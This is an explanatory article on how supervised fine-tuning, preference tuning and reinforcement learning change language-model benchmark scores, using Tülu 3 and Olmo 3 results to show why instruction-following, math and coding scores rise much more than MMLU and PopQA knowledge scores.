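# Why post-training raises instruction-following, math and coding scores more than knowledge scores

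## How language models are trained and what the tests measure

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it in two broad phases. The first uses trillions of tokens to produce a base model. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training raises some test scores a lot and others hardly at all.

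*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, compared 8-billion-parameter base models from Meta's Llama 3 series after fine-tuning on either the older Tülu 2 mixture of prompts and responses or the new Tülu 3 mixture. On IFEval, a test of whether responses obey checkable instructions, the score rose from 42.3 with the older mixture to 72.8 with the new one. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, it rose from 61.8 to 62.1. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance in which questions were included shifts a score by roughly 0.4 points either way, and the 0.3-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

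### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Language models are pretrained on large amounts of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from crawled sources and academic PDFs, among others. They released the data and intermediate versions of the models for every stage of training. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually follows more probable. A fact repeated in many documents leads to many such adjustments. This is how a model acquires parametric knowledge, meaning facts stored in its weights rather than supplied in the prompt.

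Midtraining uses the same training signal on a smaller, selected set of data. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens aimed at code, math and general-knowledge questions, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught the models to handle long documents. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data to prepare the models for later stages. A base model of this kind has therefore already been trained on questions with worked answers, which makes the contrast between "before" and "after" post-training less clear.

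Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on prompts paired with example responses and learns to reproduce the responses token by token. The Tülu 3 mixture has 939,344 prompts. People wrote some of the responses, and strong models such as GPT-4o wrote others. About 36 percent of the prompts are math, 15 percent are code, and 11 percent are labeled "knowledge recall". This category covers a collection of classical language-processing tasks, plus exercises on scientific papers and tables.

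Preference tuning comes next, commonly by direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training item is a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and training maximizes

log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy made before this stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one. Lambert and colleagues used 354,192 preference pairs and a variant of this method that corrects for response length.

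The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which needs prompts but no responses to imitate. The model writes its own attempts, a program checks each one, and an attempt that passes earns a fixed reward. Tülu 3 used math problems with known answers, along with instructions that a program can verify. Olmo 3 extended the method to code and general chat. RLVR provides less feedback than SFT because it scores each response as a whole, while SFT gives a correction at every token. The model must also produce a successful attempt by itself before there is anything to reinforce.

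Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. SmolLM3, a small open model, was post-trained on 37.5 billion tokens after 8 trillion of pretraining and 3.2 trillion of midtraining. Post-training takes a larger share of machine time. It took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, partly because they ran each stage several times to find good settings.

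### What each test asks and how scoring works

IFEval, the test with the thirty-point rise, was introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts built around 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a response entirely in lowercase. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a response within the limit passes even if it names the wrong person.

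Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring also checks it without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold text, and accepts it if any version passes, so a chatty opening doesn't have to make a response fail. The Tülu scores use the loose rule and count a prompt as passed only if the response meets every instruction in it. IFEval has no fixed chance level, although a model can satisfy some instructions by accident. For example, most answers about an ice rink would be under 487 words even without a word limit.

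The math tests check a final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, with 1,000 reserved for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. Only that final number counts toward the score, but writing out the steps first helps a model get it right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer without the steps, its score fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. Researchers now call these written steps a chain of thought.

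*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder test, MATH, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two marbles he can choose. The answer is 7. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the reference answer, treating different notations such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Guessing adds very little to the score because there are no answer options to choose from. The dataset includes problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and ranks them at its highest level of difficulty. Developers now also use recent AIME exams as separate tests. The best model of 2021 scored 6.9 percent on MATH, while Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores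 96.2 percent on MATH and 78.1 percent on the 2025 AIME.

For coding, the grader runs the model's program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Each problem provides a function's name, its inputs and a short description of what it should do, and the model must write the body. A typical function might check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The code must pass a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. Random text will not pass them, so the chance level is practically zero.

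Coding tests often allow several tries and are scored by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives the usual estimator, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems. Here n is the number of samples per problem, c is the number that pass, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in ten samples, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is 100 percent, so the choice of k can greatly change a score. The HumanEval scores for Tülu 3 are pass@10.

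Another weakness of old coding problems is that they end up in training data. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) describes a test that keeps adding new problems for this reason, and reports signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval.

In the original version of MMLU, the model only has to answer with a letter. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from practice exams and other free sources. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25 percent. One asks for the embryological origin of the hyoid bone (the second and third pharyngeal arches). The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the evaluator takes as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability.

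Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test to measure knowledge from pretraining, but some questions require reasoning rather than recall, such as how to find the number of five-player teams in a group of 30. Some later evaluations also let the model reason in writing before it answers. The Tülu 3 model that scores 62.1 in the comparison of mixtures scores 65.9 in a table that specifies a chain of thought.

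A recall test has no answer options to choose from. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from templates and facts in Wikidata, a public database. One question is "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?", and the answer is Sarajevo. A response counts as correct if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it, so GPT-3 got credit for naming two people as producers of the film *The Faculty* when only one was the listed answer. Unlike MMLU, PopQA has no fixed score that random guessing would produce, but some answers are still guessable. A person's name can suggest their nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a color. Questions about obscure subjects are much harder. GPT-3 correctly answered 35 percent of all the questions but only 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects.

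SimpleQA was designed to be harder. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, which left 4,326 questions. One example is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (the answer is Michio Sugeno). A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o declined to answer 1 percent of the questions and got 38.2 percent right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35 percent and got 28.9 percent right, but of the questions it attempted, it got 44.5 percent right, compared with 38.0 percent for GPT-4o. The overall percentage correct therefore depends on how readily a model guesses as well as on how many facts it has learned, and post-training could change how readily it guesses without changing the facts it has learned.

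Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3 percent of their questions were faulty. But in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found wrong labels, an uneven mix of topics and redundant questions, and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis is one explanation for why post-training raises IFEval scores steeply while MMLU scores stay flat. Zhou, Liu and colleagues named it in *LIMA* (2023), before the Tülu 3 results were published. The hypothesis is that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for post-training) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that if alignment is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained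 model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from the community sites Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set contained about 750,000 tokens, one sixty-thousandth of the post-training data later used for Olmo 3. Crowd workers compared the responses of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 58 percent of those with Google's Bard. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

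This result was striking in the spring of 2023 and made the hypothesis famous, but the models used for comparison are long obsolete. A more important limitation is that people voted on which of two responses read better, which is a different measurement from a program that checks a sum or runs a unit test. People can prefer an answer for its style, which post-training can teach according to the hypothesis.

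Test scores are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It predicts a flat MMLU score, since fine-tuning should leave the model's knowledge unchanged. The rise on IFEval also seems to fit, because so many of the instructions concern format. Gains in math and coding fit less easily. A correct solution to a competition problem is hard to describe as a format, unless the base model could already find the solution but failed to on most attempts. Test scores could also contradict the corollary that a small set of examples is enough. If it is correct, larger training mixtures should soon stop raising scores.

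A higher score after post-training may reflect an ability that training surfaced or one that it created. Post-training surfaces an ability when the base model could already do the task under some prompt or with enough attempts, and training makes it do so reliably. It creates an ability when the model learns to do something the base model could not do under any feasible prompt or number of attempts. The distinction depends heavily on what counts as "feasible", which formal definitions try to specify.

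Suppose a base model solves a certain MATH problem in 5 of every 100 attempts, and after post-training it solves the problem in 90. Its pass@1 on that problem has risen from 5 to 90 percent. The base model already had a better than 99 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so post-training made an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one. If the base model had failed thousands of times, under every prompt that anyone tried, post-training would probably have added the ability, though no number of failures could prove it.

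Repeated attempts at a question are informative only when guessing is unlikely to produce the right answer. On a four-option MMLU question, random guessing picks the right answer at least once in ten tries about 94 percent of the time. Guessing is a smaller problem on recall tests, but it still occurs. A base model that answers "Sarajevo" once in twenty attempts may have Zijah Sokolović's birthplace stored in its weights, or it may be guessing Bosnia's largest city because the name is Bosnian.

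## How much each score rises as post-training grows

The thirty-point rise on IFEval and the 0.3-point rise on MMLU come from a larger comparison. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on each of the two mixtures, then scored all four models on a dozen tests, six of which are in the table. These models received only supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | 8B, Tülu 2 | 8B, Tülu 3 | Errors removed | 70B, Tülu 2 | 70B, Tülu 3 | Errors removed |
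|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 42.3 | 72.8 | 53% | 57.7 | 82.1 | 58% |
| HumanEval | 66.9 | 86.2 | 58% | 86.8 | 92.9 | 46% |
| GSM8K | 60.4 | 76.2 | 40% | 83.2 | 91.1 | 47% |
| MATH | 14.0 | 31.5 | 20% | 33.1 | 53.7 | 31% |
| PopQA | 23.3 | 29.3 | 8% | 44.1 | 48.6 | 8% |
| MMLU | 61.8 | 62.1 | 1% | 76.0 | 79.4 | 14% |

The "errors removed" columns correct for a weakness of raw points. A model that scores 83 has only 17 points left to gain, while a model that scores 14 has 86. Dividing the gain by the room that was left puts both on one scale:

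share of errors removed = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

On IFEval, the 8B model trained on the older mixture failed 57.7 percent of the prompts. The newer mixture raised the score by 30.5 points, which cut the failure rate by 53 percent (30.5 / 57.7). The same calculation gives 20 percent for MATH (17.5 / 86.0) and 1 percent for MMLU (0.3 / 38.2). Guessing does not distort the MMLU figure much. If a model picks at random among four options on the questions it can't answer, it misses about three-quarters of them both before and after training, so that factor cancels out when the improvement is divided by the original failure rate.

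In this comparison, PopQA rises by 6.0 points at 8B and 4.5 points at 70B. On a test with about 14,000 questions, differences of that size are far larger than chance would produce. MMLU is flat at 8B but not at 70B, so only the 8B models show a sharp contrast between MMLU and the steeply rising IFEval.

The 70B model's 3.4-point gain on MMLU could be partly due to a lucky run. Lambert and colleagues trained the model three times with different random seeds and kept the best run. Its average over all the tests ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, while five runs of the 8B model stayed between 59.8 and 60.1. The base models are also a mix of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, so differences in pretraining may account for some of the gap.

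PopQA scores may have risen because the newer Tülu mixture lowered the model's recall less than the older one did, rather than because it taught the model any facts. Fine-tuning can lower recall, and PopQA scores vary widely even among models that got most of their facts from much the same pretraining. Two other public mixtures, applied to 8B Llama 3 models, gave scores of 20.8 and 29.7, and Meta's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scores 20.2. A score for the base model would help to settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

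### Separating size from content

The Tülu 3 mixture is larger than its predecessor and also contains different data. To isolate the effect of size, Lambert and colleagues trained models on smaller samples of the final mixture, keeping each dataset's share the same. The average score kept improving up to the full mixture, and GSM8K improved a lot. Scores fell with more data on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions. TruthfulQA scores also fell from the previous mixture to the Tülu 3 mixture, from 49.4 to 46.8 at 8B and from 57.8 to 55.7 at 70B.

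More data stops helping when it repeats the same prompts. Lambert and colleagues tested this in preference tuning with UltraFeedback, a public collection with four responses to each prompt. They paired the responses in more ways, which increased the number of preference pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 without adding new prompts. The average score stayed about the same, and the GSM8K score fell slightly. Scores rose when they added pairs with new prompts instead.

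Ettinger and colleagues found a case in which more fine-tuning lowered every score. They took a 7B development version of Olmo 3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, a model that scored higher than theirs on all ten tests. AIME 2025 fell from 58.8 to 52.8, IFEval from 79.7 to 76.0 and MMLU from 76.1 to 72.6. They then used the same responses as the preferred half of preference pairs, with responses from a tiny Qwen model as the rejected half, and AIME 2025 rose to 66.3. Their explanation is that the model had already trained on better examples and had little left to gain from imitating these, but could still learn from the contrast between good and bad responses.

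What the data contain matters at least as much as how much there is. Lambert and colleagues removed one type of data at a time from the Tülu 3 mixture and retrained the 8B model:

| Mixture | Share of prompts removed | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | MMLU | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 62.1 | 29.3 |
| Without math data | 36% | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 29.5 |
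| Without persona data | 30% | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 29.4 |
| Without WildChat | 11% | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 28.9 |
| Without safety data | 12% | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 29.5 |

The persona data are synthetic. To keep the prompts varied, Lambert and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write math problems, coding problems and instructions from the point of view of many invented people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks. WildChat is a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.

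Removing the persona data lowers the IFEval score by 19.2 points. Of the roughly 285,000 persona prompts, only 29,980 (3 percent of the full mixture) train precise instruction following, and these almost certainly account for the drop. The other persona prompts are math and coding exercises. They make up 27 percent of the mixture, but removing them has little effect on the math scores. MATH drops by 1.4 points and GSM8K rises by 0.6. The mixture still has about 114,000 other math prompts, which seem to produce most of the math gains.

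When all the math datasets are removed, the GSM8K score falls by 12.1 points, which is most of the newer mixture's 15.8-point lead over the older one. The MATH score falls by only 8.0 points out of a 17.5-point lead, so more than half of the improvement on competition math remains. The reason isn't clear, but the coding data might teach step-by-step work that carries over to math, or the newer responses might be better written.

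Lambert and colleagues also kept some tests out of development and ran them only on finished models. Removing the math data lowered the score on one of these, DeepMind Mathematics, from 32.3 to 23.3, so the math data helped with more than the tests that guided the choice of data. The persona data, by contrast, did not raise the score on a new instruction-following test with 52 types of instruction that IFEval lacks. The model scored 17.6 with the persona data and 18.0 without them.

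Leaked test questions are another possible reason for gains in math and coding. To limit leaks, Lambert and colleagues searched the training prompts for runs of eight tokens that also appear in test questions. They removed 11.3 percent of the NuminaMath collection because that portion overlapped with the MATH test. The search can catch a problem in which only the numbers have changed, but it can miss a thorough paraphrase.

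MMLU stays between 61.0 and 62.4 in every row of the table, and PopQA between 28.9 and 29.5. Removing the WildChat conversations has the largest effect on either test, lowering MMLU by 1.1 points. Removing math problems that make up more than a third of the mixture does not lower MMLU.

None of these experiments removed the "knowledge recall" data. Despite its label, this data would be an odd way to teach facts. Of its 104,982 prompts, 89,982 are classical language-processing tasks from FLAN v2, a collection that earlier Tülu mixtures also used. These tasks, like the exercises on papers and tables, mostly give practice in using information that the prompt supplies. Because so little of the mixture is aimed at teaching facts, a flat knowledge score is less surprising.

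The base model can matter as much as the fine-tuning mixture. After training on the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 8B scores 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scores 49.4. That 17.9-point gap is about as large as the gain from replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with Tülu 3. A version of the Qwen model with extra math pretraining reaches 56.4. These gaps come from what the models learned before fine-tuning.

### Preference tuning and reinforcement learning in Tülu 3

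The next table shows how the Tülu 3 models' scores change over the two later stages. Its MMLU scores were measured with a chain of thought, so the 8B model starts at 65.9 instead of 62.1.

| Test | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RLVR | 70B, SFT | 70B, DPO | 70B, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
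| HumanEval | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |

At 70B, preference tuning reverses the usual pattern and improves knowledge more than instruction following. MMLU rises by 4.4 points, which removes 21 percent of its errors, while IFEval rises by 0.5 points, which removes 3 percent. Errors on MATH fall by 19 percent.

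The MMLU gain from preference tuning more likely comes from the chain of thought than from the model having more facts available. Reasoning helps with many MMLU questions, and preference tuning changes how a model reasons in writing. If preference tuning had made more facts available, the score on PopQA, a test of plain recall, should have risen too, but it fell by 2.3 points at 70B and didn't change at 8B.

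The small gain on IFEval at 70B may also reflect the choice of preference data. The 8B model's data included 19,890 pairs built from the persona instructions, and in each pair the rejected response breaks one of the prompt's requirements. Lambert and colleagues left these pairs out of the 70B mixture. They also tried persona pairs for math and coding, but these did not raise the scores they were meant to improve and slightly lowered the average.

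TruthfulQA scores, which fell with more fine-tuning data, recover during preference tuning, rising from 46.8 to 56.1 at 8B and from 55.7 to 67.9 at 70B. The GPT-4o judge that ranked the responses scored them for honesty and truthfulness. Lambert and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback with its TruthfulQA questions removed. Both stages probably changed which answers the model favored, since it is very unlikely to have forgotten hundreds of facts in one stage and relearned them from preference pairs in the next.

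Reinforcement learning used about 30,000 prompts, made up of the training problems of GSM8K and MATH and 14,973 instructions that a program can check. The gains are largest on the benchmarks that match these prompts. At 8B, GSM8K rises by 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3, while MMLU falls by 0.5 and PopQA by 0.2. The 8B gains are probably slightly overstated, because Lambert and colleagues saved versions of the model throughout training and picked the one that did best on MATH and IFEval. At 70B, GSM8K stays at 93.5, which was already close to the ceiling.

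The results are clearer for a version with 405 billion parameters, because its reinforcement learning used only MATH problems. Its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during preference tuning, then rose to 67.3 in 75 steps of reinforcement learning, gaining more than 5 points in the first 25. Over those 75 steps, MMLU rose from 86.6 to 87.0 and PopQA from 55.4 to 55.5.

In Tülu 3, HumanEval scores don't rise in the stages after supervised fine-tuning at either of the smaller model sizes, so the large gains in coding come entirely from that first stage. The drop from 86.2 to 83.9 at 8B is about four of the test's 164 problems, so it may be noise.

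### Which small changes in Olmo 3 are real

Many of these differences are only a point or two. Ettinger and colleagues measured how much scores vary between runs of the same model. They ran each test three times on 14 models, sampling new responses each time, and averaged the standard deviations. The averages were 0.88 points for IFEval, 0.54 for AIME 2024, 0.29 for LiveCodeBench, 0.25 for MATH, 0.22 for MMLU and 0.16 for PopQA. GPQA, a small set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, varied most, at 1.48.

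If a test's score has standard deviation s across runs, the difference between two independent runs has standard deviation √2 × s. Twice that, or about 2.8 × s, is a reasonable threshold for a real difference, since chance alone would exceed it only about one time in twenty. The threshold is 0.6 points for MMLU and 2.5 for IFEval, so a one-point change is evidence of a real difference on MMLU but close to meaningless on IFEval.

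The next table applies these thresholds to Olmo 3 Think 32B, which writes a long chain of thought before each answer. Of its two final versions, version 3.0 had 750 steps of reinforcement learning, and version 3.1 continued on the same prompts to 2,300 steps. The AIME threshold comes from the 2024 exam.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 3.0 | RLVR, 3.1 | Change from SFT to 3.1 | Noise threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
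| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | +9.9 | 2.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | +11.9 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | +7.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | +1.1 | 0.6 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −2.2 | 0.4 |

The gain on IFEval is four times larger than the noise, and the gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench are eight or nine times larger. MMLU's gain of 1.1 points is probably also real, but it removes 7 percent of the remaining errors, compared with 61 percent for IFEval and 35 percent for AIME. PopQA's score clearly fell. Only the change on MATH can't be distinguished from noise, because the model had almost no room left to improve on it.

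These thresholds cover only the randomness in the model's responses, not the choice of questions, which matters for AIME. Ettinger and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at every problem, which makes the score very stable, but the exam has just 30 problems, so a gain of 11.9 points amounts to fewer than four problems. The thresholds also leave out random variation between training runs, which can be considerable, judging by the three 70B Tülu models.

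Only the amount of training changed between versions 3.0 and 3.1, so comparing them is the best test in either project of how that amount affects scores. Tripling the number of training steps added 5.6 points on AIME 2025, 4.8 on IFEval and 20.5 on IFBench, which tests types of instruction not in IFEval. The MMLU score rose by 1.0 point and the PopQA score fell by 1.0. Ettinger and colleagues stopped because they ran out of computing power, and they note that performance had not fully leveled off.

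The smaller Think model, with 7 billion parameters, gained more on MMLU. It scored 74.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 74.8 after preference tuning and 77.8 after reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Ettinger and colleagues skipped preference tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, and the score again rose, to 77.4. The gain of about 3 points is therefore repeatable, and it removes 12 percent of the errors. The training data may help explain it. The 104,869 prompts for reinforcement learning include 7,129 college-level exam questions with reference answers, which resemble MMLU far more than math or coding problems do.

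Olmo 3 also has Instruct models, which give short answers without a long chain of thought. From supervised fine-tuning to the final version, the 32B Instruct model's score rose from 8.2 to 57.9 on AIME 2025 and from 74.4 to 93.4 on MATH, but only from 79.0 to 80.9 on MMLU. Its IFEval score rose even less, from 87.7 to 88.8, because supervised fine-tuning had already brought it close to its final level.

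The fifty-point rise on AIME is one of the largest in the project, but much of it is probably the recovery of an ability the model had before it was trained on short answers. Ettinger and colleagues built the Instruct models from the Think models after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model, and at 32B that Think model already scored 66.2 on the same exam. Training on short, direct answers lowered the score to 8.2, and the later stages recovered most of the loss. Scores on this exam depend heavily on response length. The table of Instruct scores alone doesn't show this earlier drop.

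PopQA follows an odd but consistent path in Olmo 3:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Think 32B (3.0) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 |
| Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score by about 4 or 5 points in every case, and reinforcement learning then lowered it. All these changes exceed the noise threshold. It seems unlikely that the models learned thousands of facts about obscure people and places from preference pairs and then lost them.

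Another possible explanation is that PopQA accepts a correct answer anywhere in the response, so a longer response that names more candidates is more likely to be marked correct. Ettinger and colleagues observe that preference tuning tends to make responses longer. In Tülu 3, where preference tuning did not raise the PopQA score, each prompt included 15 example questions with answers, which would keep response length steady. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

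The Instruct models score much higher on SimpleQA, the other recall test, where they have access to a search engine. The 32B model scores 84.7. Without search, the 7B Instruct model's score falls from 79.2 to 3.3.

### When MMLU moves by ten points or more

Fine-tuning can change MMLU scores a great deal, in some experiments as much as it changes math scores. While choosing data for the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, OLMo 2, on 100,000 examples of written-out reasoning, then added up to 100,000 examples from one other source at a time. The model scored 52.4 on MMLU with the reasoning examples alone, 64.1 with persona instructions added, and 66.5 when they instead added SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of problems with verified solutions.

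The persona instructions specify things like the number of paragraphs, so they could hardly have taught the model enough law, medicine and history to raise its score by 12 points. The same data raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, so a likely explanation is that the model got better at giving its answer in the requested form. On this view, the score of 52.4 understated what the model already knew, because it had trouble with the answer format.

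The 7B Olmo 3 base model scores 66.9 on MMLU. After supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reason at length before answering, the resulting Think version scores 74.9. The Instruct version starts from the Think version and is fine-tuned to answer briefly. It scores 67.1, losing nearly all of the eight-point gain.

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump for an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. The model's MMLU score rose by nearly 14 points, to 68.46, during a stage of training on roughly 100 billion tokens of reasoning examples. The paper calls this stage midtraining, but 46 percent of the data came from the supervised fine-tuning mixture for Olmo 3 Think 32B, and most of the rest came from another company's post-training data.

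Eleven points of that gain had come by the first checkpoint, about halfway through the stage, and the second half added only 2.8. Ciarfaglia and colleagues let the model reason in writing on these tests, which it had not yet learned to do in their format during pretraining. The early jump may therefore reflect both a better model and a more favorable way of testing it. The later 2.8 points are easier to interpret because all the midtraining checkpoints were tested the same way.

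The next stage of EngGPT2's training, supervised fine-tuning, makes its knowledge scores even harder to interpret. Ciarfaglia and colleagues assembled a dataset for this stage, called "Metrics Alignment", from the training questions of common benchmarks. It includes GSM8K problems, AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and MMLU training questions rewritten in the format of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test with up to ten options per question. They excluded all test questions and say they wanted to teach the model to give answers in the structure that evaluations require. This training could raise the model's MMLU-Pro score without increasing its knowledge of the subjects tested.

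## What MMLU measures besides knowledge

A model can answer an MMLU question correctly by recalling the fact, working out the answer, or guessing. It also has to match its knowledge to one of the lettered options, and if it answers in writing, a program has to find the letter in the response. Post-training can change any of these, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge.

A rough formula shows how the parts combine:

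score = f × [k + (1 − k) / 4]

If a model knows or can work out the answers to half the questions, guesses blindly on the rest, and always gives a response in which the scoring program can find an answer, it scores 62.5 percent, close to the scores of the 8B Tülu models. If it becomes able to answer another 4 percent of the questions, its score rises by only 3 points, because it was already guessing a quarter of those correctly. If instead the program can't find an answer in a tenth of the responses, the score falls to about 56 percent, even though the model has lost no knowledge.

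### Why one model has two MMLU scores

The original method compares the probabilities the model gives each answer letter, so every answer is readable, but the model cannot reason before answering. In the other common method, the model writes a chain of thought and a program searches the text for the final letter. Reasoning can then raise k, but a badly formatted answer lowers f.

This difference explains why the 8B Tülu 3 model has two MMLU scores after supervised fine-tuning, 65.9 with a chain of thought and 62.1 in the comparison of mixtures. That comparison gives no settings, but when Lambert and colleagues compared prompts for MMLU, the same model scored exactly 62.1 with five example questions and no chain of thought, so that is almost certainly the setting. They also tried three ways of asking for written reasoning, and tested the model after preference tuning and several models from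 other developers, including Ministral 8B:

| Prompt | Tülu 3 8B, SFT | Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Change | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain of thought | 62.1 | 64.4 | +2.3 | 65.9 |
| Step by step, first wording | 62.5 | 57.8 | −4.7 | 53.1 |
| Step by step, second wording | 65.2 | 67.4 | +2.2 | 66.5 |
| Concise summary of reasoning | 65.6 | 68.8 | +3.2 | 68.2 |

The three requests for reasoning mean nearly the same thing, but preference tuning lowers the MMLU score by 4.7 points under one of them and raises it by 3.2 under another. Ministral scores almost 13 points lower with the first step-by-step wording than with no chain of thought. Such drops could come from unreadable answers, or from long reasoning that leads a model away from a fact it would have recalled directly. Lambert and colleagues chose the concise summary prompt because it helped in the most subjects. It improved the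 preference-tuned model's score in 81 percent of subjects, compared with 17 percent for the first step-by-step wording.

If the newer Tülu mixture made the model better at reasoning in writing, the comparison of mixtures could not show it.

Math scores also depend on format. Lambert and colleagues found that accepting answers in three formats instead of one could raise a MATH score by up to 10 points. In an extreme case, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 0.05 percent on MATH with a prompt setup adapted from base-model evaluations and 67.17 percent with a chat prompt that included one worked example.

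### Answers that the scorer can't read

The 12-point rise from persona instructions in the Olmo 3 experiments is the clearest sign that something other than knowledge can move MMLU. Ettinger and colleagues tested several additions to the same small base mix, and two replacements for its coding data:

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | IFEval | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 52.4 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 31.0 |
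| With safety data | 53.8 | 40.9 | 74.2 | 30.1 |
| With multilingual data | 54.4 | 39.6 | 74.0 | 33.9 |
| With chat data | 58.3 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 31.7 |
| With persona instructions | 64.1 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 31.3 |
| With SYNTHETIC-2 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 35.5 |
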